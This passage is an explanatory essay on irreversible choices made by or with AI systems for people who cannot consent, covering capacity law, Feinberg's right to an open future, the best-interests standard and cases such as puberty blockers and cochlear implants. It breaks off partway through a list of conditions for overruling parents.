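# Irreversible Choices Made by AI for People Who Cannot Yet Consent

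## Who cannot consent, and what an AI might decide for them

Proxy decision-making means choosing on behalf of someone who cannot choose. Parents do it for infants. Relatives and doctors do it for adults with advanced dementia, and courts step in when they disagree or when there is no relative to ask. Legislatures do something similar on a much larger scale when they pass laws that people not yet born will live under. Most of these choices are small or easy to correct later, but a few are major and hard to reverse, such as an operation on a child or the sale of an old man's home. Researchers now propose giving AI systems a part in these choices, which raises the question of how such a system should treat the options it closes for someone who can neither agree nor object.

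Many patients need someone else to decide for them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults, and around 40 to 45 per cent of psychiatric inpatients, could not make their own key treatment decisions. Part of the case for an AI proxy is that there may be nobody else to do it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes a shrinking pool of family caregivers in ageing countries, and six of the fifteen people in its own study, all aged forty or over, could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

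### What it means to lack capacity

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, in England and Wales, a person lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives a slightly different list, which nearly all theorists accept: choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation, which the Act does not list, requires the patient to believe that the facts apply to him, so a man who can recite the dangers of gangrene but insists that his own black foot is healthy would not meet this requirement.

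The test applies to one decision at one time, so the same woman may be able to decide who visits her but not whether to sell her flat, and she may be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make at night. According to the official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, a loss of capacity can be partial, temporary or fluctuating. A software patient record with one permanent field for "lacks capacity" would therefore often be wrong. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for AI agents that share out work in dementia care, rules out treating a diagnosis as a permanent, global loss of agency.

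Someone wrongly judged to have capacity goes unprotected, while someone wrongly judged to lack it loses the power to run her own life. A finding of incapacity gives the final say to a proxy (many writers say "surrogate"), meaning whoever decides for a person who cannot, whether a relative, a doctor, a court or an AI system. The person's present wishes still matter, and the proxy has to ask what they are.

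### Four groups

A proxy who wants guidance from the person can use the values that person settled on while able to, or try to anticipate the judgement they will one day be able to make. Not everyone has both, and some people have neither.

| Who | Past self with settled values? | Later self who could approve or object? |
|---|---|---|
| People who had capacity and lost it | Yes | Only if capacity returns |
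| People who will gain capacity, such as most children | No, though older children have firm views | Yes, if they live to gain it |
| People who will never have capacity | No, though many have attachments and things they care about | No |
| People who do not yet exist | No | Yes, for those who come to exist and gain capacity |

Medical ethics often uses a coarser division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* separates the formerly competent from the never competent, which groups a healthy toddler with an adult who has had a severe cognitive impairment since birth. This makes sense if a proxy can use only past decisions, since neither person has any from which to reconstruct a choice. But it hides a large difference when the choice is irreversible, because the toddler will probably grow up, live with the result and have an opinion about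 it. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, therefore sort young patients by future as well as present capacity. They point out that if a patient will never gain capacity, nobody can check a prediction of what that patient would autonomously have wanted. There is no later self to ask, and no adult with capacity who was once in the same position.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into the table's rows. A patient with delirium could consent before and quite likely will be able to again by next week, while a patient with advanced dementia usually will not regain that ability. Even when a patient's past wishes are known, they can be a poor guide. The encyclopedia's entry on advance directives gives the hypothetical example of a woman who prized her intellect and wanted no treatment to prolong her life if she developed dementia, and who now has dementia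 and enjoys gardening and music. A child with a terminal illness may seem to belong in the same row as other children, but she will never become the adult whose approval a proxy might hope for.

Sometimes the choice itself determines which row a person belongs in. Wilkinson and his co-authors discuss Hannah, a twelve-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant, although her doctors expect her to die within months without one. If everyone respects her refusal and she dies, she will never reach adulthood and be able to regret or endorse it. The real girl behind the case changed her mind, had the operation, and at eighteen said she was glad, but only patients who survive can give that judgment.

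### Options, and what makes a choice irreversible

An option is a course of action or way of life that a person could still take up later. Foreclosing an option makes it unavailable or prohibitively difficult to take up. Proxies do this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* mentions the child who trains intensively as a musician and so loses careers that another education would have left open. Every upbringing involves losses like this, so an AI system that counted every closed option as a harm would object even to ordinary choices such as piano lessons.

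Irreversibility is a better warning sign, but the term is vague. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time only flows one way. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) analysed 91 papers that relied on the term or its opposite and found that about three quarters gave no definition. The useful question for a proxy is what anyone could do about the effects afterwards.

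- A later decision can undo them. A proxy moves a man's savings from one ordinary account to another and can move them back.
- Nobody can undo them, but something else can make up for them. A proxy scraps a car that its owner would have kept, and the owner's money buys one just as good.
- Someone can undo them, but only until a deadline. A seller in England can withdraw from a house sale until the two sides exchange contracts.
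- They are permanent, and nothing makes up for them. A surgeon removes healthy tissue that will not grow back.

An irreversible choice is one whose effects nobody can later undo or adequately compensate for. Removing the tissue is irreversible from the first cut. The house sale may become irreversible on the day contracts are exchanged, depending on whose house it is. A landlord who is paid the price of a flat has lost little, but someone who has lived in the same rooms for forty years may have lost something that money can't replace.

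Sunstein distinguishes two kinds of loss that call for different responses. The first is the loss of flexibility, which economists measure as option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when more will be known later. This is a reason to delay, but it fades once there is nothing more to learn. The second is the loss of something unique that nothing else can match, which is just as bad however much is known.

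Buhr and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody can ever reverse, such as extinction, from changes that are irreversible only on a timescale that people care about. When a proxy decides for someone, that timescale is the rest of that person's life, so damage that takes fifteen years to repair is a setback for a child of four but probably permanent for someone who is eighty.

### Why doing nothing also decides

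Even a cautious AI system cannot avoid irreversible choices by never acting, because treatments stop working if they come too late, offers lapse, and appeal periods run out. The test of capacity in the *Mental Capacity Act* reflects this by covering the foreseeable consequences of "failing to make the decision" as well as those of deciding either way. Hannah's refusal is the clearest example, since the permanent result would follow from not performing an operation.

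In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "drifting" for entering a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. An AI agent that keeps asking for confirmation while a deadline passes has let its user drift. "Never take an irreversible step" therefore cannot be a complete rule for such an agent, because sometimes every available choice, including silence, permanently rules something out.

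### Three roles for an AI system

In the mildest role, the system advises a human proxy, who decides. Funer and Hempeler describe three uses that Annette Rid and David Wendler imagined for a preference predictor, a statistical or AI system that estimates what a particular person would choose. It could aid discussion, serve as a weak default that stands unless the proxy objects, or serve as a strong default that only compelling reasons can override. A later proposal would give an algorithm priority over the family in making the decision when the patient has no legally authorised proxy. In a study by Sim and colleagues, participants who each trained an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them wanted a similar range of roles for it. Some wanted a tool for reflection, some an advocate to speak for them, and some a proxy whose decisions a human would approve. Human approval is weaker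 protection than it sounds because, as Ji notes, people with formal authority can still rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice.

An AI can also act with a user's authority to sign, pay, sell or cancel. The common law has long had rules for human agents who do this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens by defining an agent as one who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's right of control. Dementia takes away the principal's ability to exercise that control. CLIC's *Agency*, a legal guide from Hong Kong, cites the 1910 case of *Yonge v Toynbee* for the traditional rule that an ordinary human agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity. Software does not stop automatically when this happens, so it can keep acting with the user's passwords.

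A lasting power of attorney is the usual way round the problem because it continues after the person loses capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act*, only an adult individual can hold one, or a trust corporation if the power covers only property and affairs. An AI system in England and Wales can therefore act only through someone who holds the power. That person's duties to the principal vary by jurisdiction. Virginia's statute, which the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 398* (2026) re-enacted with amendments in April, requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to serve the principal's best interest.

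An AI's widest-reaching role is setting rules that many later people inherit. In Ji's everyday examples, a welfare agency turns need into a predicted cost, or a school turns merit into a score. The system that produces the number then helps determine which futures are practically open to people, often before they know there was anything to choose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme version, in which AI enforcement and permanently loyal AI supporters let a regime or a constitution last for an extremely long time. This is usually called lock-in, a state of society, institutions or values that later people would find very hard to change. The same work raises the possibility that technology will let one generation shape the preferences of the next. Later people might then approve of their rules because those rules had shaped their preferences.

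### Three invented cases

The people and institutions in these cases are invented.

Ines is four and has a sixth finger on her left hand. She can move it and feel with it, and it does her no harm, but other children have begun to stare. Removing it now would leave a smaller scar and take less recovery time than removing it when she is sixteen. Removal is permanent at either age. Her parents cannot agree, and the hospital's AI system will advise them.

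Owen is seventy-nine and has dementia. While he was well, he set up an AI agent to pay his bills and manage his property. His daughter, who holds a lasting power of attorney, has left it running under her authority. The agent can sell his house, and a buyer's offer expires on Friday. The money would pay for a good care home near her. Owen used to say that he would leave that house in a coffin, but now he sometimes asks when he can go home while sitting in his own kitchen.

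An AI system runs the Basin Trust, which divides a river's water among eleven towns. In its first year, with the founders' approval, the system fixed each town's share and required all eleven towns to approve any change in five votes spread over twenty-five years. The founders wanted to stop any one generation from draining the river. People born sixty years later have water because of that rule, but the shares no longer match where the water is needed, and they have no practical way to change them within their working lives.

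### The main views

The first view, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that a proxy should keep a person's important options open until the person can choose among them. The second, the best-interests standard, is that the proxy should choose whatever is best for the person overall, even if that closes options. The third, substituted judgment, is that the proxy should choose what the person would choose if able. The last is that the proxy should put off an irreversible choice while there may be more to learn. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the "quasi-option value" of the economists Arrow and Fisher.

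These views can happen to support the same choice. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to Ines would leave her finger alone until she is sixteen, and so would someone who only thinks she will know more by then. But if the operation were safe only before the age of six, waiting would rule out removal just as surely as surgery rules out keeping the finger, and her parents could no longer decide by trying to "keep her options open". In Owen's case the views diverge. His old remark about the coffin weighs against the sale, his comfort may weigh for it, and there is little point in waiting because his capacity is not coming back.

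The *Mental Capacity Act* draws on all four. It requires the proxy to decide in the person's best interests and, in doing so, to consider a less restrictive alternative, the person's past and present wishes and values, and whether and when capacity is likely to return. It does not specify how much each should count. A human proxy can decide that case by case and may never put the weights into words, but whoever builds an AI system for Owen's daughter has to include some way of setting them.

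## The view that future options belong to the person

One approach is to exclude some choices from the weighing. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that certain decisions already belong to the adult the child will become. Parents, doctors and the state hold these decisions for her until she grows up, roughly as a trustee holds money, and they wrong her if they close them off before then.

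### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted rights by who can hold them. Adults and children share A-C rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only autonomous adults have A rights, such as the right to vote. C rights belong mainly to children and come in two kinds. Children have dependency rights to food, shelter and protection because they cannot provide these for themselves. Rights-in-trust resemble an adult's rights to choose, except that the child cannot use them yet and somebody has to save them for her. Together, a child's rights-in-trust make up her right to an open future.

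Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) quotes Feinberg's best-known example, a two-month-old infant who cannot yet walk but already has a right to walk down the pavement. Anyone who cut off her legs would violate that right before she took her first step. For Feinberg, the right really belongs to the future adult, "whose autonomy must be protected now" (quoted in Murdoch, *Re-defining an Open Future*, 2014).

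Because the right protects the future adult, it can restrict the child as well as her parents. Darby (2013) mentions tattoos and vasectomies as things parents may refuse a child on this ground, in an article about circumcision titled *The child's right to an open future*. Darby adds that parents' power to refuse a permanent change does not entitle them to impose one.

The right also depends on there being a future adult who can make the choice. It covers Ines, but it gives little protection to a child whom doctors expect to die young and none to Owen, who will not regain capacity. They have other claims on a proxy, but the proxy is not preserving a choice for them to make later.

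### Two more years of school

Feinberg tested his idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three parents from Amish communities took their children out of school at fourteen and fifteen, after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each parent five dollars. The parents believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. An expert witness testified that compulsory attendance would eventually destroy the Old Order Amish church community in the United States. The Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. It also found that missing a year or two of school would not damage the children's health or leave them unable to support themselves.

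Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the majority opinion, worried that by keeping the children in school the state would largely settle their religious future. According to Murdoch, Feinberg objected that the state's reason for stepping in should be to let the children settle that future themselves, and that Burger had paid little attention to their interest in choosing their own work. Feinberg wrote that an education that fits a child for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably his other options".

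Lee (2025) reports in *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* that Feinberg preferred the opinion of Justice White, who had voted with the majority. Lee nonetheless presents Feinberg as condemning the ruling. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, explains why Feinberg could accept the result. White reasoned that the two years made only a minor difference to the child's interests but might decide whether the sect survived.

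Bandman finds this inconsistent and sides with Justice Douglas, who dissented in part. Douglas insisted that children "themselves have constitutionally protectible interests", as Foster (2009) quotes him in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*. Bandman asks how many teenagers who leave after the eighth grade ever go back. If few do, missing two years may mean they lose every career that needs a degree. The charge of inconsistency holds only if the right is absolute. If a strong enough reason can override it, Feinberg can consistently accept a small loss to the child for the sake of a community's survival. But then he is weighing the child's options against other people's interests, and the answer depends on how many options the child loses by missing two years of school.

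### Davis and choices made before birth

The bioethicist Dena Davis, whose work Darby summarises, thought those two years could close off many options, because a child who later wanted to leave the Amish might never catch up. She also applied Feinberg's idea to reproduction and genetics. Her simplest case is sterilisation. A small child cannot reproduce but will have the right to as an adult, so she already has a right not to be sterilised. Davis argued that parents should leave tests for adult-onset diseases until the child is old enough to decide. She also objected to choosing a child's sex before conception, because she thought it strengthens the parents' expectations and makes gender stereotypes harder to escape.

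Davis treats permanent changes to the body differently from most upbringing. A person raised as a secular Jew can become a Roman Catholic, even if some of the earlier influence remains, but a person deafened before birth may have no way to gain hearing. In her hypothetical, a couple who are deaf for non-genetic reasons want a deaf child, so the mother deliberately catches an infection that causes deafness in babies. Davis concludes that if being deaf is less desirable than hearing, their daughter Ann has been harmed.

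Many deaf people would reject that "if", since they regard deafness as a culture with its own language. Davis's argument works for Ann, but it cannot show in the same way that a deaf couple wronged their child by seeking out a deaf sperm donor, as newspapers reported one couple had done in 2002. Ann would have existed and could have heard if her mother had avoided the infection, whereas a different donor would have meant a different child. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this as the non-identity problem. In *Is selecting better than modifying?*, v. Hammerstein, Eggel and Biller-Andorno (2019) apply it to embryos. They argue that choosing one embryo over another does not harm the child who is born, because her alternative was never to exist, but that editing an embryo the parents would have implanted anyway can harm the child.

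### From the adult's choice to the child's

By 2014, applied ethicists commonly cited Feinberg as having proved that the right exists. Millum looked for the proof in Feinberg's essay and reconstructed it in five steps.

1. Adults' autonomy rights protect certain choices.
2. If a right protects someone's choice, nobody else may make it without a very strong justification.
3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have these rights.
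4. So when they are adults, nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification.
5. So nobody else may make those choices for them now without a very strong justification.

Millum accepts the first four steps of the argument and rejects the fifth. He says that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what that person decides now. Suppose Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but he says yes today, so Bailu may borrow it. A young child makes no autonomous decisions for others to respect, and the decisions she will make in twenty years don't bind anyone yet.

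The pen is an imperfect comparison, because Amitabh's present permission outweighs his future refusal, while an infant gives no permission. People can also violate a right before anyone is able to exercise it. Someone who hides a bomb with a thirty-year timer violates the rights of the people it kills, including those born after he set it. So the fact that the infant is not yet an adult is not enough to defeat Feinberg's argument.

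The argument lacks a reason to think that the adult will have a right to the particular option that somebody closed. The bomb's victims have a right not to be killed. But as Millum points out, an adult's right to own property does not entitle her to any particular piece of property, and her right to choose her work does not obviously entitle her to have had violin lessons at six. The comparison with a trustee has the same problem, because a trust deed specifies which money the trustee must keep, and there is no such deed for options. In a note, Millum leaves open whether his point about present decisions applies to people who are not yet autonomous. His objection shows that Feinberg's proof is incomplete, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

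Millum thinks the cases of the severed legs and the sterilised child are misleading in two ways, though they seem to fill the gap because both children plainly lose something they had a right to keep. Cutting off an infant's legs violates her present right to bodily integrity, and it would be wrong even if she were never going to walk. She also loses a whole capacity, which is worse than losing access to some of the places she might have walked to. Neither case shows how many careers or languages a parent must keep available. The first point also applies to Ines. A surgeon who removes her healthy finger needs a good reason today, whatever she may want at sixteen.

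### Which options count

Millum distinguishes three readings of the right. On the weak reading, it protects only the child's growth into someone who can make her own choices. The moderate reading adds a reasonable or especially important set of options and the skills to use them. The strong reading covers everything an adult's autonomy rights would protect, as far as feasible. Because few philosophers dispute the weak reading, it doesn't settle many arguments about what parents may do.

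Feinberg's wording varies on how many options should be kept open. He wrote that education should send a child into the world with "as many open opportunities as possible", but elsewhere he objected only to the loss of "certain key options". In a passage quoted in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (Jorgensen, Athéa and Masson, 2024), he also said that the right was plausible "only in some, not all respects", and admitted that his formula did not specify which.

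Millum argues that Feinberg's method nevertheless leads to the strong reading. The method is to take each adult right, list the actions it protects, and work out which capacities, skills and opportunities those actions need. Any of these that an upbringing could close off goes into the trust, and the method gives no reason to leave any of them out.

Both versions of this right have results that are hard to accept. Freedom of political speech protects publishing a newspaper and broadcasting on television, so if the right requires others to provide options, parents or the state would have to give every young adult the means to do both. If it only requires others not to close options, ordinary parents would still violate it. Millum imagines Graeme, who declines a free baptism for his baby daughter although a local sect admits only people baptised as infants. He also imagines Shamina, who takes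 a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have closed an option for good or made it much harder to take up, but it is difficult to believe that either has violated a child's rights.

The strong reading also requires someone to judge which upbringing leaves the most options, but options have no natural unit. Medicine might count as one option, one for each specialty, or one for each hospital that might hire her. A proxy who counts many kinds of career but few kinds of religion may rank the same two schools in the opposite order from a proxy who does the reverse.

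Even with an agreed unit for counting options, opening one option often closes another. The Court in *Yoder* said that Amish children learn to enjoy physical labour and prepare for the obligations of adult baptism during adolescence, and that high school was a serious barrier to their joining the community. If that is right, two more years of school make it easier to become an engineer and harder to become an Amish farmer. A similar trade-off arises between depth and breadth. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day may become good enough to play professionally. If she instead spends an hour each on the violin, football, chess and Mandarin, she keeps more options open but probably won't reach that level on the violin.

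Claudia Mills (2003), in *The child's right to an open future?*, questions whether keeping a child's future open is possible, or even desirable. The political theorist William Galston similarly objects that families cannot help shaping their children. Murdoch replies that Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values, and objected only when their influence took away the child's freedom to choose differently as an adult. This is a fair answer to Galston, but it does not resolve the violin example, because the four hours the girl spends on the violin cannot be spent on anything else, however open-minded her parents are.

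The moderate reading does not require counting all of a child's future options. In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), Mianna Lotz concludes that parents must help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options", together with skills such as critical reflection. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), similarly ask for a reasonable range of opportunities and the abilities to pursue them. The young violinist's parents would meet this standard if she could also read well, think for herself and earn a living in some other way. They would not have to show that her childhood left her with the most options possible.

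But someone still has to say which options are valuable and what range is reasonable. Millum argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, which is implausible, and cannot produce the moderate one, which needs a list of important options drawn from other values. Millum notes that when Lotz works out what parents owe, she relies on other philosophers' arguments about helping people become autonomous instead of Feinberg's method. Similarly, the hospital that builds an AI adviser for Ines's parents could not work out from adults' rights which of her options to protect, so it would have to write a list and defend it.

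Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, denies that children have any distinctive right to an open future, whether that means having options provided or having them left alone. He argues that when claims based on this right are justified, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights already justify them, and that talk of an open future only obscures the considerations that matter. His two examples are genetic tests for adult-onset disorders and selection for disabilities.

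Dropping the right would make a practical difference in some cases. Suppose Ines's parents could show that surgery now would make her life slightly happier overall. That would be a reason to go ahead under the best-interests standard, but under a right-in-trust they would still have to leave the decision to her unless the benefit amounted to a very strong justification. Jeremy Garrett, whose view Lee discusses, takes a middle position. He thinks a right is too rigid and treats an open future as an interest for the proxy to weigh. Millum's objections to Feinberg's derivation are convincing, but they do not settle whether a few choices deserve protection even when protecting them leaves the child somewhat worse off. A defender of the right has to argue for each of those choices separately.

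### Opposite conclusions about puberty suppression

Puberty blockers stop the body from releasing sex hormones, which halts puberty. Doctors have prescribed them for children with gender dysphoria, distress at a mismatch between the body and the person's sense of their own gender. Treatment can start at the first signs of puberty, in some children as early as nine, and many patients later take testosterone or oestrogen. Jorgensen and colleagues argue from the right to an open future that medical transition should be delayed until adulthood, while Lee argues from the same right that young people should decide for themselves about blockers as far as is feasible.

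Jorgensen and colleagues write that a child who starts puberty blockers in early puberty and goes on to hormones will not be able to have biological children, and that clinical experience suggests sexual function may suffer too. Blockers also interrupt the years in which bone mass roughly doubles. Nobody can be sure how the child's sense of gender will develop, and an eleven-year-old may not be able to understand what infertility would mean at thirty. They conclude that a decision this large should be left for the person to make as an adult.

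Lee starts with the options a person loses if puberty blockers are refused. Without them, puberty changes the voice, breasts and skeleton, and later surgery is expensive, risky and cannot always reverse the changes. Making everyone wait until eighteen rules out the treatment, because by then puberty is over or nearly over. Lee argues that the losses from blockers are smaller and that doctors can reduce them by monitoring bone health and offering to freeze eggs, sperm or tissue beforehand.

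Both sides acknowledge that their preferred course involves some loss. Jorgensen and colleagues recognise that the changes of puberty are hard to reverse, and Lee accepts that fertility preservation is costly and complicated and that some techniques are experimental.

The two articles disagree partly about facts. On bone density, they rely on many of the same studies. Jorgensen and colleagues emphasize that in most of them bone mass did not fully catch up after patients started hormones, while Lee emphasizes that it recovered partly or fully. Both descriptions fit a partial recovery, so the articles still disagree about how much the shortfall matters. Lee cites evidence that it has a negligible effect on fractures.

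A deeper disagreement is about why nearly all the children who start blockers go on to hormones. Jorgensen and colleagues fear that taking blockers makes children more likely to take hormones, and that it may prolong dysphoria that would otherwise have passed. In older studies of children whose dysphoria began early, it resolved during or before puberty in 61 to 98 per cent of cases. Critics replied that these studies included children who were merely gender-nonconforming, but a reanalysis still found a rate of 67 per cent among those who met the full diagnosis. Today's patients are mostly adolescent girls, and Jorgensen and colleagues say that the natural course of their dysphoria is uncertain. Lee's alternative explanation is that the children who go on to hormones really are transgender, benefit from blockers and therefore choose hormones as well.

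Either explanation would account for a high continuation rate. A comparison with similar children who waited could help distinguish between the two explanations, but Jorgensen and colleagues, writing in early 2024, found no randomised trial of blockers for gender dysphoria. Lee cites researchers who consider such trials unsuitable, partly because participants would know which treatment they were getting.

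The two articles also disagree about suicide. Lee cites studies linking lack of access to blockers with worse mental health and a higher risk of suicide, and suicide would close every option. Jorgensen and colleagues find no compelling evidence that blockers reduce suicide. They report an annual suicide rate of 13 per 100,000 among patients of England's youth gender clinic, which is several times the rate for the patients' peers but low in absolute terms.

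Even with better evidence on these points, people could still disagree about which options matter most. A proxy has to compare the chance of having biological children with the chance of living in a body that never went through an unwanted puberty, and Feinberg doesn't say how. People could also disagree about whether a proxy is as responsible for options that nature closes as for options that a doctor closes. If the right only forbids interference, it is a stronger objection to giving the drug than to withholding it. If it also requires adults to provide important options, withholding the drug needs as much justification as giving it.

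The last disagreement is about when a choice stops being held in trust. Both articles quote Feinberg's remark that a child past infancy is already an adult in some respects, and that birthdays such as the eighteenth are only approximations. Jorgensen and colleagues emphasise how slowly self-control matures and the doubts that Dutch clinicians and parents expressed about young patients' competence, while Lee emphasises research in which most adolescents showed the abilities that capacity requires. On Lee's view, a fourteen-year-old who has capacity for this decision can already exercise the right herself, and may close some of her own options, as adults do.

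## The view that welfare comes first

Both sides of the argument over puberty blockers had to decide which options matter most, and Feinberg's right gave them no way to do it. The best-interests standard does, because it holds that an option matters only as far as having it makes the person's life go better. Suppose a boy's parents are so anxious to keep his future open that they move him to a new school in a new country every year. At eighteen he speaks five languages and could live almost anywhere, but he has never kept a friend for more than ten months and has been miserable since he was six. His parents have wronged him even though he has more options than most people.

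The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended the standard in *Deciding for Others* (1990). They argued that a proxy should do whatever most promotes the good of the person who cannot decide. For a child, the proxy should normally be a parent, because parents know the child best and care about her most. This argument gives parents no independent right to enforce a choice that serves her badly. Buchanan and Brock also gave other grounds for parental authority, one of which, according to *In defence of the best interest standard*, is that families need some freedom from outside control for intimacy to grow.

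Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, defend the standard too, but they doubt that parents are such good judges. A father knows what his daughter likes and what frightens her, but he may not know which treatment would be best for her. Devotion can also cloud his judgement, and the judge in one English case about a baby on life support wrote of "the flattering voice of hope".

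### Ideal, guide and limit

Critics and defenders of the standard often mean different things by it. *Non-beneficial pediatric research* draws on the philosopher Loretta Kopelman, who distinguished three uses. The standard can be an ideal that shapes policy, a guide to choosing reasonably among the available options, or a limit past which outsiders may overrule a parent.

The best-interests standard requires what is literally best for a child only when it is used as an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on children's rights points out that the best thing for a sick child would be the most skilled staff in the finest hospital, with no expense spared, and that nobody thinks her parents owe her that. Used as a guide, Kopelman's version of the standard requires the proxy to focus on the child and "select wisely from among alternatives". Used as a limit on parents, the standard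 has to be looser still, because otherwise the state could take over whenever a parent fell short of the best.

Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, objects that Kopelman's version "no longer seems to be a best interest standard". Diekema has a point about the name, because when Kopelman and a co-author discussed state coercion of parents, they asked for clear evidence of likely and serious harm, which is close to what Diekema wants. Bester (2018), in *The best interest standard and the ethical work it does*, complains that critics attack a version very different from the one its defenders hold. Bester adds that the standard's failure to resolve an intractable dilemma does not refute it, since such cases strain every moral principle. Bester thinks its main achievement, which people now take for granted, was to put the child at the centre of decisions about her and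 displace the older view that children are their parents' property.

### How much a future option weighs

If a six-year-old girl has cancer in both ovaries and will die unless surgeons remove them, almost everyone would operate, even though she could then never have children who are genetically hers. People who believe in a right to an open future would operate too, because she will have no options if she dies. The welfare view and the open-future view differ if the growth would not kill her but would leave her in severe pain until she was eighteen. Someone who holds her fertility in trust needs a very strong justification for surgery and has to ask whether the pain provides one. On the welfare view, the twelve years of pain count in full from the start, because her childhood is as much a part of her life as the years after it. The welfare view also explains why her fertility would not matter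 if some other illness were certain to kill her at ten.

Even when welfare comes first, the child's future options still count. *0–18 years*, guidance from the GMC, the regulator of British doctors, lists six things to consider besides what is clinically indicated, without ranking them. Five are the views and beliefs of the people involved, and the sixth is which choice will least restrict the child's future options.

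A proxy deciding for Ines, the four-year-old with the extra finger, could start with *p*, the chance that she would grow up wanting to keep it. If she would have had it removed anyway, surgery now spares her a larger scar and some years of being stared at, a gain of *g*. If she would have kept it, surgery now takes away something she would have valued, a net loss of *l*. Early surgery is better for her on average when (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × *l*. If *p* is one in ten, her parents should go ahead if the loss would be five times as large as the gain, and wait if it would be ten times as large. Someone who thinks a good life includes making such choices oneself would count a further loss from operating now, whatever Ines would have chosen.

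Putting welfare first avoids the problem of counting options, since a career the person would never have wanted adds nothing to their welfare. But it works only if somebody can compare different harms, such as a scar and the loss of a finger.

Cochlear implants are an easier case, at least for hearing families. An implant bypasses the damaged parts of the ear and sends signals along the auditory nerve. Bradfield (2021), in *Hearing Parents' Voices*, reviews studies in which children who received an implant before eighteen months understood and spoke better than those who received one later, with poorer results for those implanted after the age of three. After ten years, implanted children's hearing and speech were comparable to those of hearing children. If a proxy waited until the child could consent, the child would therefore lose most of the benefit. The operation carries risks, including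 infection and nerve damage, and it takes away the chance of growing up Deaf in the way that some Deaf people value. But implanted children can still learn to sign and join the Deaf community, and Bradfield concludes that implants improve children's lives and widen their choices.

Religious circumcision of boys is a harder case. Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need?*, cites the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser's argument that it is difficult to see how the practice serves the child's best interests, although many cultures accept it as harmless. It permanently removes healthy tissue, and a man who wants it can have it done later. A religious parent can answer that belonging to a community from birth is a benefit in itself, and that Jewish tradition calls for circumcision on the eighth day, so a man who chooses it at twenty gets something different. Whether circumcision serves the boy's interests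 depends on whether belonging is a good for him as a baby or only for his parents, and on how likely he is to stay in the faith.

### Vagueness, values and the family

Critics have long said that "best interests" is too vague to guide anyone. Even the organisers of a Council of Europe conference held to promote the idea called it "vague, indeterminate, yet very central". The vagueness comes partly from uncertainty about the future, which affects every serious decision, and partly from disagreement about value. *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment*, an article in The Conversation by the developers of a rival approach, lists freedom from pain, a long life, close relationships and the ability to play as parts of a child's well-being, and notes that there is no straightforward way to add them up.

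When there is no agreed way to add up a person's interests, the proxy's own values determine the choice. Diekema gives the example of Jehovah's Witness parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child. If they are right about salvation, the transfusion may be worse for the child than death. Courts order it anyway without counting salvation, which in effect takes a side, but so does deferring to the parents. Archard and colleagues argue that reasonable disagreement alone favours neither the parents nor the doctors, and the child may grow up not to share the belief for which his parents would have let him die.

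The remaining objection is that the standard ignores the rest of the family. Diekema points out that nobody forces parents to pay for university, and that a parent who drives to get a coffee with the children in the car exposes them to a risk that doesn't benefit them. Archard and colleagues reply that a child's interests include a family that functions, so a treatment that is medically second best can be best for her overall if it keeps her parents and doctors talking to each other. This reply handles many cases. In one Australian case mentioned in The Conversation's article, parents declined artificial feeding for an undernourished disabled child so that the child would stay light enough to lift. Being easy to lift may well have mattered to the child too. The reply fails when the benefit goes to somebody else, as when the money needed for one child's treatment had been meant for her brother's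 schooling. His interests count because he is a person, whether or not she gains from his education.

*‘Best interests’ in paediatric intensive care* reports interviews in which clinicians were sympathetic to family interests, while parents said they thought only of their child. The researchers suspect that some parents did not notice their own interests.

### Harm as the limit

Diekema would keep best interests as a guide for whoever is deciding and use a different test for overruling them. Under this harm threshold, the state may step in only when the parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the alternatives. Eight conditions must all hold:

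1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so that preventing it requires immediate action.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent it.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy.
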